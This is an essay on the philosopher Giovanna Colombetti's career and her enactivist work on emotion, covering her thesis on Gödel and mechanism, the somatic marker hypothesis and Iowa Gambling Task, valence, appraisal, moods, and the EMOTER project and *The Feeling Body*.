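# Giovanna Colombetti: career and work in the philosophy of emotion

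## Education and early posts, 1993–2007

Giovanna Colombetti is Professor of Philosophy at the University of Exeter in England. She is best known for extending enactivism to emotions, moods and feelings. Enactivists hold that a mind belongs to a whole living organism interacting with its surroundings, and that a brain alone is not enough to have a mind.

Her first two research projects had a different subject, the idea that the mind is a kind of computer. Many philosophers and psychologists of the later twentieth century thought that the mind moves from one internal state to the next by rules, as a program does, and that the rules matter more than the material that carries them out. In the strictest version of this view, a human mind is a Turing machine, the mathematician Alan Turing's abstract model of step-by-step calculation.

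### Florence: Gödel and the mind–computer debate

Colombetti studied philosophy at the University of Florence from 1993 to 1999 for the laurea, a combined bachelor's and master's degree. On her Exeter staff page, *Professor Giovanna Colombetti*, she translates the title of her thesis as "The role of Gödel's incompleteness theorems and quantum mechanics in the mind-computer debate", but does not say which side of the debate she took. Marisa Dalla Chiara and Marco Giunti supervised the thesis, and she also collaborated with Bruno Marchal at IRIDIA, a laboratory of the Université Libre de Bruxelles.

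The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* traces the debate from its start in a 1961 article by the philosopher J.R. Lucas. Lucas started from a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system S (a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference) that contains a moderate amount of arithmetic, one can construct a sentence G that amounts to "S does not prove G". If S did prove G, G would be false, and a sound system cannot prove a falsehood. So S does not prove G, and since G amounts to exactly that, G is true.

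Lucas applied this to machines. A machine has a limited stock of operations and starting assumptions, so in principle someone could write down a formal system whose theorems are the arithmetical claims the machine can produce. The machine will never produce that system's G, yet a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. Lucas concluded that this machine is not an adequate model of the person's mind, and neither is any other machine a mechanist might propose. Adding G to the machine's axioms does not help, because the enlarged machine has a new G.

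The argument's weak point is consistency. An inconsistent system proves everything, including G, so a person who might be machine S can be sure of G only after making sure that S is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that S, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. Hilary Putnam raised this objection with Lucas in conversation before the article appeared. Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are mistakes rather than a settled policy, and that people generally drop them once they notice them. That seems right, but it does not provide the certainty the argument needs. Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that the system behind a human mind might be so complicated that no human could write down its G.

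The physicist Roger Penrose brought quantum mechanics into the argument, which he reworked in books of 1989 and 1994. He reasoned that if mathematical understanding is not computation, consciousness must draw on something in physics that no computer reproduces, and he looked for it in quantum processes in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. His 1994 version assumes that mathematicians know their own reasoning to be sound. David Chalmers thought this its most vulnerable step, and Drew McDermott noted that a faulty proof of the four-colour theorem, published in 1879, had stood for eleven years. Penrose replied that only "unassailable" truths count, not correctable slips, but McDermott found the notion far too vague. S.A. Klein doubted that quantum effects would show up in something as warm and floppy as a brain, and Chalmers asked why quantum processes should give rise to experience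 any more than computations do.

Most logicians who have closely examined Lucas's and Penrose's arguments reject them. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, refutes both versions, and the philosopher Raatikainen counts Gödel and Turing among those who found such straightforward arguments flawed. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel instead asserted that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. His theorems therefore neither prove nor refute the computational view of the mind, and anyone who wants to reject it needs other grounds, which enactivists look for in biology.

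### Birmingham: a program that reasons about minds

In 1999 Colombetti moved to the University of Birmingham for a one-year MSc in Cognitive Science. For her final project she used ATT-Meta, John Barnden's AI system, to reason about desires and emotions. The name combines "attitudes" and "metaphor". The attitudes are what philosophers call propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case.

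*Combining Uncertain Belief Reasoning and Uncertain Metaphor-Based Reasoning* (Barnden 1998) describes how a user gave ATT-Meta its input. Because the system did not read English, the user coded the literal meaning of two or three sentences by hand as logical formulae, then set a goal, such as establishing whether John believed that Sally was right. The system worked backwards from the goal, through its rules, to the facts in the input. Every hypothesis carried one of five labels: certain, presumed, suggested, possible or certainly not. A rule could make its conclusion no more certain than the rule itself or its least certain premise. Where several rules supported the same conclusion, the system used the strongest support.

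For other people's beliefs its main method was simulation. Barnden, in *Simulative Reasoning, Commonsense Psychology and Artificial Intelligence*, works through a small case in which the system starts with three formulae about a man named Xavier ("bel" stands for "believes", and the arrow for "if … then"):

- bel(Xavier, tall(Mike))
- bel(Xavier, tall(Mike) ⇒ short(Sue))
- bel(Xavier, short(Sue) ⇒ clever(Sue))

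The system strips the "bel(Xavier, …)" layer from each statement and temporarily treats what remains as its own facts. It derives short(Sue) and then clever(Sue) by two ordinary inferences, then restores the layer to get bel(Xavier, clever(Sue)). Alternatively, the system could be given an explicit theory of how believers reason and apply it at every step. This takes more computation because the system has to carry the belief layer through each inference.

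ATT-Meta rated a belief reached by simulation as "presumed" at most, since the real Xavier may not have drawn the inference, or may know something that counts against it. If the input metaphorically described two ideas as far apart in John's mind, ATT-Meta could also block the conclusion that he had put them together.

Desires and emotions were a less obvious subject for such a system. Barnden remarks in the same chapter that AI researchers had largely confined simulation to deductions from beliefs, while philosophers had given more thought to other mental states. ATT-Meta did have some useful features. In *ATT-Meta Project*, Barnden mentions a scale of degrees, on which John might like Mary to a medium degree, and the ability to nest beliefs about beliefs to any depth. Colombetti gives no details of how she used the system or what resulted. Such a program reasons about emotions from reports,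 as a listener does. Barnden said he was not trying to establish what mental states really are, but Colombetti later took up that question for emotions.

### Sussex: Andy Clark and the extended mind

Colombetti wrote her doctorate at the University of Sussex between 2000 and 2004, under the philosopher Andy Clark. Two years before she arrived, Clark and Chalmers had published "The Extended Mind", an article about where the mind ends. Their best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, just as someone else would recall it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argued that if the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and he relies on it as constantly and readily, then the address in it is one of his beliefs, even though it is outside his skull.

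The argument is that a process counts as mental because of its function, whatever it is made of. This is compatible with much of the computational view of the mind, since a computation can be done partly on paper.

In her first paper from Sussex, *Complexity as a new framework for emotion theories* (2003), Colombetti objected to models that divide the mind into layers and look for the single event that triggers an emotion. One such model was Aaron Sloman's design for an artificial emotional agent, which has a reactive layer for automatic responses, a deliberative layer for planning, and a third layer that monitors both. Supporters of such designs cited neuroscientists who traced basic fear to the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, and more sophisticated fears to a route through the cortex.

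Colombetti answered that the agreement between engineers and neurologists proves little, since both had inherited the same ancient division between passion and reason. That is a good reason not to treat their agreement as independent confirmation, though it does not show that the division is false. She preferred dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how systems change over time, which can describe thoughts, feelings and bodily responses as continuously influencing one another, with none coming first.

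### York: Evan Thompson and enactivism

In 2003, while completing her doctorate, Colombetti began a postdoctoral post in "Cognitive Science and the Embodied Mind" at York University in Canada. Her supervisor was Evan Thompson, who had written *The Embodied Mind* (1991), the founding book of enactivism, with Francisco Varela and Eleanor Rosch.

Its central notion is autonomy, in a technical sense that Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) trace to "autopoiesis", or self-production. A living thing constantly exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, and its parts keep changing, but these processes keep regenerating the organisation that makes them possible. Autonomy is the general form of this idea, which Varela extended in 1979 from living cells to other domains.

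The standard example is a bacterium swimming towards a higher concentration of sugar. Its metabolism turns sugar into the energy and material it uses to repair its membrane and molecular machinery, and that machinery keeps the metabolism going. The bacterium dies if this loop stops, so conditions in the water can be better or worse for it. Sugar is food only in relation to an organism that lives on it.

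Enactivists call an organism's evaluation of its surroundings "sense-making". In "From the Embodied Mind to Incorporated Objects", an interview with the Finnish philosophy magazine *niin & näin*, Colombetti describes sense-making as constructing a perspective from which the physical and chemical world acquires meaning. The world then becomes what the biologist Jakob von Uexküll called an *Umwelt*, the environment as the organism experiences it.

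On this view, life is sufficient for mind, and the simplest minds need no brain. People need a brain for much of their thinking, but it is not sufficient, because cognition requires the whole organism. Colombetti holds that language and culture give human sense-making new forms, rather than just adding skills to the kind found in bacteria. People and bacteria are alike only in being precarious systems that maintain their own organisation. She later argued that sense-making is always affective as well as cognitive.

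A sceptic will not accept that maintaining itself gives an organism a point of view. Colombetti says that one cannot properly understand the bacterium without assigning it a perspective, yet a biochemist can describe the receptors that detect sugar and the filaments that drive the cell without mentioning one. An enactivist can reply that this explains how the bacterium swims but not what makes the swimming go well or badly *for the bacterium*. That may be right, but it takes a further argument to show that this "for" amounts to a mind, however simple, and is not just a convenient way of describing organisms.

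### Where Clark and Thompson differ

Philosophers now group Thompson's enactivism and Clark's extended mind under the label 4E cognition, for embodied, embedded, enactive and extended, though the two positions are not easy to combine. "Embodied" stands for the claim that the body beyond the brain shapes thinking, and "embedded" for the claim that thinking relies on its surroundings.

Clark identifies cognition by what a process does, while Thompson holds that the process must belong to a living system. Otto's notebook is not alive and maintains nothing, so if cognition requires a living organism, it is hard to see how the notebook could be part of his mind. Michael Wheeler concluded that the two theories are incompatible. Others, eventually including Colombetti, have defended a combination. The natural way to combine them is to say that the notebook need not be alive itself as long as a living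 creature's sense-making runs through it.

In *Making Sense of Sense-Making*, Thompson and Stapleton (2008) compare the theories on four points: whether cognitive processes are internal or external, how cognition relates to emotion, what status the body has, and how "incorporation" differs from "mere extension". An object is incorporated when a person experiences it as part of her own lived body, as a blind person does with a cane. Otto's notebook can function as memory even if he experiences it only as an object in his hand. Clark's functional test can therefore include objects that a test based on lived experience would exclude.

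Enactivists also disagree about whether a mind has a location. Some reject the question because they hold that the mind is a relation and that relations have no location. Colombetti told *niin & näin* that this view gives too little weight to the materialism in enactivism. If organisms physically realise minds, she argued, one can ask where the processes are, even if their boundaries turn out to be flexible and blurred. On this point she is closer to Clark than some other enactivists are.

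### Trento, Harvard and Exeter

Colombetti left York in 2005 for a second postdoctoral post, at the Center for Mind/Brain Sciences of the University of Trento in Italy. She spent ten months of her two years there at the Cognitive Neuropsychology Laboratory at Harvard University. By then she had begun to publish with Thompson. *Giovanna Colombetti's publications* lists a triple issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* on the experience of emotion that the two edited in 2005. In 2007 she joined what was then the Department of Sociology and Philosophy at Exeter.

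## First work on emotion theory, 2003–2009

After criticizing layered models in 2003, Colombetti turned to the concepts that emotion researchers use every day, starting with the division of emotions into positive and negative.

### Positive and negative emotions

Researchers call the positive or negative character of an emotion its "valence". In *Appraising Valence* (2005), Colombetti found more than half a dozen meanings of the word. Her article appeared in the journal issue on emotion experience that she edited with Thompson, alongside contributions by Louis Charland, Jaak Panksepp and James Russell, whose uses of the concept she discusses.

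The word "valence" entered psychology in the 1930s through a translation Colombetti thinks questionable. Kurt Lewin had written of an object's *Aufforderungscharakter*, the way it invites someone to act, and his translators chose "valence" because English had no good equivalent. In this sense valence belongs to the object. If a child wants to climb a tree but is afraid of it, the tree has both a positive and a negative valence. Later researchers applied the word to behaviour, feelings, facial expressions and the judgements that trigger emotions, often without explaining which they meant.

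Suppose a colleague insults a woman and she gets angry. The insult repels her, so its valence in Lewin's sense is negative. Her anger probably feels unpleasant, and she judges what happened to be bad. The insult also thwarts something she wanted, so her anger is negative by the definition Michael Dyer used in his computer models. But her anger makes her go after the colleague, so it is positive by the definition of the neuroscientist Richard Davidson, who held that positive emotions involve approach. T.C. Schneirla, who had applied "valence" to behaviour in 1959, classed aggression as negative, so even two researchers who both look at behaviour disagree about her anger. Moral judgments of anger differ too. Buddhist writers count it among the states to avoid, while a therapist may welcome it in a victim of abuse who has so far felt only guilt.

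Davidson's work shows the problem with moving between these meanings. He had evidence that approach depends more on the left prefrontal cortex and withdrawal more on the right, but he often went on to claim that positive emotions in general, and pleasant feelings too, depend on the left hemisphere. Anger does not fit this claim, because it is usually unpleasant and yet involves approach. Contentment does not fit either, as Davidson acknowledged.

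Researchers could avoid such slips by defining their terms, but Colombetti also makes a more ambitious claim, that emotions do not divide into opposites at all. An angry woman who cannot punch her colleague may keep away from her and spread gossip until the colleague loses her job, using withdrawal as a means of approach. Someone whose best friend gets the job he wanted may be glad and miserable at the same time. Some psychologists explain such cases as rapid switches of attention, like seeing a drawing first as a duck and then as a rabbit. Colombetti suggests that they may be more like a sweet-and-sour dish, in which one cannot really attend to the sourness without the sweetness.

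She concluded that the two-way division hinders even researchers who use it with care. Barrett (2006), in *Valence is a basic building block of emotional life*, took nearly the opposite view, that valence is basic and invariant because it comes from the human capacity to judge whether something is helpful or harmful. Colombetti's examples do not quite rule this out. She allows that mixed feelings might fit a model by David Watson and Auke Tellegen, which puts positive and negative affect on two separate scales, so that both can be high at once. Mixed feelings are therefore evidence against a single scale from bad to good, but not against the two categories. She challenges the categories themselves with Charland's argument that how good or bad a feeling is depends partly on how a person attends to it, which would leave no fixed quality to measure.

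### Appraisal without a separate evaluator

Many theorists hold that an emotion starts with an appraisal, an evaluation of the situation. In the simplest version, a man's heart races only after he sees a dog and judges it dangerous. In *The Feeling Body*, Colombetti and Thompson (2008) trace this view's popularity to the 1960s and 1970s. The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued in 1963 that anger has no necessary link with aggression, since one can conceive of anger accompanied by an opposite act, such as buying flowers. Many scientists, meanwhile, thought that bodily arousal was much the same in every emotion. If so, the difference between fear and anger must lie in the mind rather than the body. Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer concluded in 1962 that people give their arousal its emotional quality by interpreting their surroundings.

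By the time Colombetti and Thompson were writing, few theorists still dismissed the body. Klaus Scherer, a psychologist who used dynamical systems theory, modelled emotion as five subsystems in continuous interaction:

- a cognitive subsystem that appraises the situation
- the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the body and supplies energy for action
- a motor subsystem for expression
- a motivational subsystem that prepares and carries out actions
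- a monitoring subsystem that tracks the other four and supports feeling

Scherer explicitly allowed arousal to alter attention and judgement. Colombetti and Thompson object that he still treats appraisal as a separate process that interprets events and controls the body. In his theory, they argue, the body can influence the evaluation but cannot be part of it, so all the personal meaning of an emotion still comes from the head.

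Colombetti and Thompson found a better starting point in the work of Marc Lewis, another psychologist. In Lewis's model, something disturbs a person's ongoing activity, and small changes in feeling, attention and arousal amplify one another. Other feedback then damps the changes until the whole system settles into a new state, which he calls an emotional interpretation. Lewis thought that emotion and appraisal merge so deeply in this process that no one can separate them in time. Yet he still counted arousal and feeling as parts of emotion but not of appraisal. In a 2005 commentary on Lewis, *Enacting emotional interpretations with feeling*, they suspected that there "may be no appraisal constituent that is not also an emotion constituent".

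Colombetti and Thompson give the example of someone walking past a stranger who glares. The face stands out as significant, the moment feels pleasant or unpleasant, and the walker's posture, expression, heartbeat, skin and muscle tone change. On the standard account, these bodily changes result from her judgment that the face is hostile. Colombetti and Thompson hold that they are part of how she takes it as hostile. In *Enactive appraisal*, Colombetti (2007) generalizes the thesis, arguing that arousal and action constitute appraisal and that theorists who separate appraisal from them give an implausible account of how emotions arise and of what a person is.

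One objection is that people can have emotions with little help from the body. In a 1966 experiment, Stuart Valins showed men pictures from *Playboy* while playing recorded heartbeats that they believed were their own. The men rated the pictures that came with faster beats as more attractive. Colombetti and Thompson reply that the false feedback may have changed the men's real arousal, as Valins admitted. They add that hearing a sound is in any case a bodily experience, since it takes a perceiving body. This second reply makes the thesis too easy to satisfy, because any experiment on perception would then support it.

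People with spinal cord injuries are a harder case, because they still have emotions despite losing much of the feedback from their bodies. Colombetti and Thompson cite findings that people with higher injuries have weaker feelings. They also point out that the vagus nerve, the facial nerves and the bloodstream still link body and brain. This is good evidence that feelings depend on the body, but Scherer could accept all of it.

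Appraisal theorists have also rejected the idea of a single judgement followed by a response. Brosch (2013) writes in *Appraisal Processes in the Construction of Emotion* that most of them see an emotional episode as an ongoing process in which appraisals keep changing and affecting the other components. This answers the objection about sequence, but it still treats appraisal as one component acting on others. If a racing heart changes a judgement, Scherer can call it feedback and Colombetti can call it part of the judging, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would decide between them. Her case rests more on which description better fits the experience of being afraid or angry.

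### Somatic markers and the Iowa Gambling Task

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis proposes that bodily changes learned through experience mark options as good or bad and so help people decide. It naturally appealed to anyone who wanted to give the body a role in the mind, but Colombetti (2008) argued in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses* that Damasio had conflated two hypotheses and had adequate evidence for neither. She thanks Alfonso Caramazza, a co-author of one of the critical experiments, for making her aware of that literature.

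Damasio developed the idea to explain the behaviour of a patient known as EVR, an accountant who had a brain tumour at 35. Surgeons removed tissue from both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. He still did well on tests of intelligence and memory, but he put all his money into a partnership with a man of questionable reputation, against his relatives' warnings, and went bankrupt. He could also spend hours choosing a restaurant.

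Colombetti distinguished indecision, such as being unable to choose a restaurant, from deciding too readily, such as rushing into a bad partnership. Damasio's explanations of somatic markers divide in the same way. In some passages, he describes them as preferences felt in the body, without which nobody could choose at all. In others, he describes them as warnings of long-term consequences, without which a person would act impulsively.

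To support the claim about long-term consequences, Damasio's group relied most on the Iowa Gambling Task, which Antoine Bechara and colleagues introduced in 1994. The player gets $2,000 in play money and turns over cards one at a time from four decks, trying to make as much profit as possible. Every card wins the player money, but some also carry a penalty. Nobody tells the player how the decks work or that the game ends after 100 cards.

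| Deck | Win on every card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $1,250, spread over five cards | –$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,250, all on one card | –$250 |
| C | $50 | $250, spread over five cards | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $250, all on one card | +$250 |

Healthy players at first favoured A and B, then switched to C and D, on average between the 20th and 40th card. Patients with damage like EVR's never switched and ended with a loss. In 1996 the researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating. In healthy players it rose before they drew a card, and rose more before they drew from A or B. In the patients it rose only after they saw the result. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients had a "myopia for the future", because they lacked the bodily signal that warns of long-term loss.

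Colombetti objects that success in this game takes no foresight. On average, a card from A or B loses $25 and a card from C or D wins $25. A player who cared only about the next card, and learned from previous ones, would therefore also start with the high-paying decks and leave them once the penalties mounted. The penalties come with the card rather than later, so a patient who disregards them is not disregarding the future.

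She also had experimental support. Tiago Maia and James McClelland found in 2004 that, from about the 20th card, healthy players could estimate what each deck would pay. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005) that the two had repeated only part of an earlier experiment, without patients or skin measurements. The reply bears on what players consciously know, but not on Colombetti's objection, which concerns the payoffs. Caramazza and his colleagues had found that when they changed the payoffs so that the profitable decks carried the larger wins and losses, skin responses were stronger before those decks. This suggests that the responses reflect the size of the amounts at stake on the next card.

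The results also do not show that people need somatic markers to choose at all. The patients kept going back to A and B, so they had a preference. People with pure autonomic failure, whose bodies produce little of the usual arousal, did better than healthy players in one study, and people with spinal cord injuries did as well as healthy players in another. Damasio could still reply that some other bodily signal had guided them, or that their brains had simulated one. Colombetti thinks this makes the general hypothesis almost impossible to refute. She recommended testing different kinds of arousal separately, and testing foresight by offering a choice between a small reward now and a larger one later.

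Her criticism of Damasio also applies to her own work. In their chapter published the same year, she and Thompson argue that spinal injuries do not count against embodied emotion, because the surviving nerves and the bloodstream still carry signals between the body and the brain. She objects that Damasio's appeal to alternative routes of this kind leaves too little to test.

### Emotions as self-organising patterns

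A theory that treats emotions as bodily patterns has to explain why fear differs from anger, and why a person's anger can differ from one day to the next. One established answer, held by Paul Ekman and others, is that humans have a small set of basic emotions, each with its own inherited mechanism, called an affect program, that produces a characteristic combination of facial expression, bodily change and behaviour. This explains why cases of anger resemble one another, but it explains less well why they vary, from shouting to cold silence.

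Psychological constructionists, including Russell and Barrett, start from the variety among emotional episodes and deny that anger has a mechanism of its own. In their view, a person has a general feeling, more or less pleasant and more or less aroused, which becomes anger when she uses the concept of anger to make sense of it in a particular situation.

In "From affect programs to dynamical discrete emotions" (2009), Colombetti took a position between them. She kept the claim that emotions come in distinct kinds but rejected the idea that a program directs them. On her account, breathing, muscle tension, attention and thought influence one another until they settle into a pattern, much as in Lewis's model. Certain patterns recur because these processes constrain one another in similar ways, and they vary because circumstances do. She later referred back to this work in *The Enactive Approach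 To Emotions* for its account of how physiological and other processes integrate into specific emotional episodes.

Barrett, Maria Gendron and Huang criticised the article, and Colombetti published a four-page reply in the same issue of *Philosophical Psychology*. They disagree about what makes many different episodes all cases of anger. A constructionist thinks it is the concept people apply to them, while Colombetti thinks the episodes share an organisation before anyone names them. To support her view, she therefore needs evidence that the processes settle into a limited number of recurring patterns, and that these correspond at least roughly to anger, fear and other emotions. The general point that bodies are dynamical systems is not enough, because a constructionist can accept it too.

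### Feeling and ethics between people

Up to this point Colombetti had mostly written about individual organisms. In 2007 Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo extended the enactive idea of sense-making to encounters and called the result participatory sense-making. In their account, when two or more autonomous beings interact, the interaction can take on a dynamic of its own and produce meanings that none of them brought to it. Their simplest example is two people who want to get past each other in a corridor but keep stepping to the same side, so that their coordination blocks them both.

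De Jaegher and Di Paolo's article and Colombetti's "Enactive appraisal" both appeared in *Enactive experience* (2007), a journal issue edited by Steve Torrance of the University of Sussex. In *Emotion and ethics* (2009), Colombetti and Torrance took up De Jaegher and Di Paolo's passing remark that interactions "often" have an affective side. They argued that if all sense-making is affective, every interaction is too.

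They start from what the philosopher Edith Stein called "sensing-in". People immediately perceive a hand resting on a table, unlike the book beside it, as something that can feel. This perception allows people to resonate with each other. In a case from the psychologist Daniel Stern, a nine-month-old girl grabs a toy with a delighted "aaaah!" and looks at her mother, who answers by shimmying her upper body. The mother's movement matches the length and intensity of the girl's joyful cry without copying it.

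Other feelings show how separate people are. Jean-Paul Sartre's example was shame, in which I find myself the object of someone else's judgement. Colombetti and Torrance think he made the encounter too hostile, since an ashamed person also shares the other's view of what she did. People can even feel embarrassed on behalf of a stranger who is behaving badly. Envy also involves imagining the other's pleasure from the inside while resenting it.

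In the ethical part of the article, Colombetti and Torrance object that the main moral theories, whether based on consequences, duties or virtues, focus on what an individual should do or be. They want to supplement these theories by assessing the interaction as well. Their main case comes from a handbook for carers, which describes two encounters with Audrey, a woman with advanced dementia who can say only a few phrases. One care assistant spoons food into her mouth while looking out of the window, and Audrey's eyes move from side to side in search of a face. Later an untrained newcomer, a punk, sits close to her, holds her gaze and gives her sips of tea. Audrey beams and nuzzles against the newcomer's hand.

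Colombetti and Torrance say that the frustration in the first encounter came partly from how the two women responded to each other, with Audrey's searching and the carer's avoidance reinforcing each other, perhaps after many earlier meals of the same kind. They say that Audrey also contributed to the happiness of the second encounter. They infer that people should be slower to blame others for what goes wrong between them and to take all the credit for what goes well.

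Colombetti and Torrance are right to recognise Audrey's part in the good encounter, since describing only the newcomer's kindness would make her a passive recipient. Their treatment of the bad encounter as a shared product is less convincing, because Audrey was looking for contact, could not leave and could hardly speak, while the carer could have turned her head. They do not deny individual responsibility, but they offer no rule for dividing it when one participant has so much more power than the other. Their approach is more useful for deciding what to change than for assigning responsibility. If the carer was bored or exhausted at the end of a long shift, as they suggest she may have been, shortening her shift would improve Audrey's next meal more than reprimanding her would.

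## The EMOTER project and The Feeling Body, 2010–2014

Colombetti's papers of the 2000s mostly dealt with one notion at a time, such as valence or appraisal. A Starting Grant from the European Research Council funded five years of work to combine these notions into a single theory. She called the project "Emoting the Embodied Mind", or EMOTER, and led it from 1 January 2010 to 31 December 2014. The University of Exeter's *EMOTER* page lists two figures for the award, £428,313 and €685,301. The sum in pounds was worth only about €500,000 at 2010 exchange rates, and the university does not explain the difference.

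CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists four subprojects for EMOTER. The first was about how emotions feel and how those feelings relate to the body. The second was about whether emotions can extend beyond the organism, a question Colombetti worked on with Tom Roberts, the project's postdoctoral fellow. The third dealt with value, from simple organisms to complex ones, and the fourth with what an embodied and emotional view of the mind implies for self-control and rationality. Colombetti also collaborated with Kim Wright of Exeter's Mood Disorders Centre and Peter Cannon of Massey University.

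Most of the project's ideas went into *The Feeling Body: Affective Science Meets the Enactive Mind*, which MIT Press published in 2014 and which was her first book. In *Giovanna Colombetti, The feeling body*, Maiese (2015) praised the book for combining scientific research with descriptions of lived experience. She added, in a passage quoted on Penguin Random House's page for the book, that many of its topics "merit further attention".

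### From staying alive to caring

The book's central argument starts from a fact about living things and ends with a claim about all minds:

1. A living system maintains itself.
2. To do so, it has to evaluate its surroundings as good or bad for it.
3. This evaluation is already a simple form of cognition.
4. The evaluation is never indifferent, because the organism's existence depends on it.
5. Cognition is therefore always affective.

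Most people accept that living systems maintain themselves. Di Paolo and Thompson add that an observer can pick out a body by many criteria, but a living body also actively keeps itself distinct from its environment. Colombetti has since told *niin & näin* that the microbiome, the enormous number of micro-organisms living inside each of us, challenges the idea of an organism as a coherent whole. That makes it harder to say whose evaluation it is, though something is still maintaining itself.

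Colombetti describes organisms as adaptive as well as autonomous, meaning that they change what they do when conditions get better or worse for them. The bacterium does this when it swims towards sugar. She adds adaptivity because self-maintenance alone does not require evaluation. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting wax and drawing in air, but it does nothing about a shortage of wax.

Whether the bacterium thereby "evaluates" anything depends on how much one takes the word to imply. Craig DeLancey, who reviewed the book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, found the underlying biology reasonable, in that organisms have purposes and one can describe their surroundings in terms of those purposes. But he saw no reason to describe "bacteria, molds, and sponges" in the rich vocabulary of human psychology. Colombetti's best answer is that she means less by these words than he thinks.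 As Patrick Seniuk noted in *The Journal of Mind and Behavior* (2015), she does not claim that all living systems are conscious, only that even the simplest relate to the world in a purposeful way. This clears up the misunderstanding, but her conclusion must then be read just as modestly.

She counts the evaluation as cognition because the organism distinguishes itself from what is not itself. In an example she takes from Uexküll, a tick that drops onto a passing dog has no concept of a self, but in a very basic sense it knows the difference between itself and the dog. Other theorists agree about what the tick does but reserve the word "cognition" for something richer. Kerrin Jacobs, in a 2014 review for *Metapsychology*, suggested that Damasio might not call such processes truly cognitive.

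Colombetti defines "affective" as "not indifferent", so any evaluation an organism makes in terms of its own needs is affective. She calls this basic concern "primordial affectivity" and argues that emotions and moods depend on it, since a completely indifferent being would not be moved by anything. Primordial affectivity requires neither consciousness nor a nervous system.

The argument works with this definition, but it proves less than it may seem to. It implies that a woman adding up a restaurant bill is in an affective state, because she is a living being with concerns, but not that she feels anything about the bill. Non-indifference may be necessary for felt emotion without being sufficient for it.

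Mog Stapleton, who had earlier written with Thompson on sense-making, points out the same gap in her very favourable review, *A Dynamic Expedition through the Affective Landscape*. She separates "structural" depth, the unfelt concern of any living system, from "phenomenal" depth, which involves experience. She suspects that only readers who already believe in a continuity between life and mind will accept the move from structural to phenomenal depth. She does not hold this much against Colombetti, because it is a version of the general problem of how matter gives rise to consciousness and little else in the book depends on it.

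To prepare for the move, Colombetti starts with Spinoza's *conatus*, the striving of each thing to persevere in its being, and then turns to the French philosopher Maine de Biran, who described what bodily effort feels like to a person. Neither philosopher explains how unfelt striving becomes felt.

Colombetti's wording sometimes blurs the difference. *Enaction, sense-making and emotion* (2010) called sense-making a "cognitive-emotional" form of understanding, and in a 2014 summary of her work she remarked that even very simple organisms can be said to have emotions. That may be true if an emotion is a self-organising pattern of the organism, as she argued in 2009, but only of emotions that do not have to be felt.

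Colombetti has separate evidence for human beings. Reviews by Marc Lewis and Luiz Pessoa showed that the amygdala, traditionally considered an emotional region of the brain, also takes part in cognition, and that the prefrontal cortex, traditionally considered a cognitive region, also takes part in emotion. These findings are a good reason to think that human thought and emotion are closely connected, whether or not bacteria have concerns.

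### Life, minds and robots

Colombetti's claim that life is sufficient for mind leaves open whether something that is not alive could have a mind. Ruling that out would require the converse, that life is necessary for mind. She came close to claiming this in her 2014 summary, where she wrote that things matter to people because people are living organisms. She added that something that is not alive makes no effort to keep itself going, and so has no reason to care about anything.

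In 2024 Colombetti contrasted enactivism with the view of Rodney Brooks, a roboticist known for machines that get around without a detailed internal model of the world. Brooks thinks a robotic body may suffice. *The strong view on the embodied mind in phenomenology* classes his approach as a weak form of embodiment, on which a mind needs only a body that moves and acts, and defends a strong form, which requires a sentient body. Colombetti's position is between these two. She requires a living body but not a sentient one, since primordial affectivity need not involve any experience.

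Someone could agree with Brooks and also believe that every bacterium has a mind. The two views conflict only if life is necessary for a mind. In that case, no non-living machine has one, however skilfully it acts, because nothing is at stake for it. A robot vacuum cleaner looks like it is preserving itself when it returns to its charger, but if it fails to get there it stops, and it works again once somebody charges it. A starving bacterium eventually breaks down, because its own activity holds it together. This difference is real, but it is a difference in mind only for someone who already accepts that self-maintenance implies caring.

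Even the stronger claim does not rule out all artificial minds. If engineers built something that continuously produced and repaired itself, an enactivist could count it as alive, whatever it was made of.

### Moods

Colombetti's account of moods extends her earlier account of emotions as patterns into which bodily and mental processes settle. In CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on EMOTER, she describes a mood as a longer-lasting pattern of the organism that makes particular emotions more or less likely. An irritable man may not lose his temper all afternoon, but it would take less than usual to provoke him. Unlike anger at an insult, his irritability is not about anything in particular. Repeated emotional episodes can also change a mood.

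Dynamical systems theorists picture such a system as a ball on a landscape of hills and valleys. The ball's position is the system's present state, and the valleys, or "attractors", are states it tends to settle into. On Stapleton's reading of the book, an emotion is the system settling into a valley, while moods and other background feelings are part of the landscape's shape. Colombetti also compares this background to a climate zone and emotions to the weather it allows. Other people and the physical surroundings can reshape the landscape, much as a tropical climate might become Mediterranean.

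This explains well why the same remark hurts on one day and not on another, but it could become circular. If the only sign of the man's irritability is that he gets angry easily, the landscape just redescribes his anger. To avoid this, researchers would have to identify the mood independently, perhaps from hormones or posture, and then predict which emotions follow. Colombetti does expect hormones to matter. When *niin & näin* asked her about head transplants, she guessed that a changed hormonal profile might give the resulting person different moods.

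### Foreground and background feelings of the body

William James argued in 1884 that without the feelings of a racing heart, shallow breath and trembling lips, nothing of fear would be left. The philosopher Peter Goldie disagreed, arguing that some emotions come with no bodily feelings. Colombetti responded by distinguishing several ways of feeling one's body. Her talk abstract *Varieties of bodily feelings in emotion experience* separates the body as an object of awareness from the body as that through which a person experiences the world.

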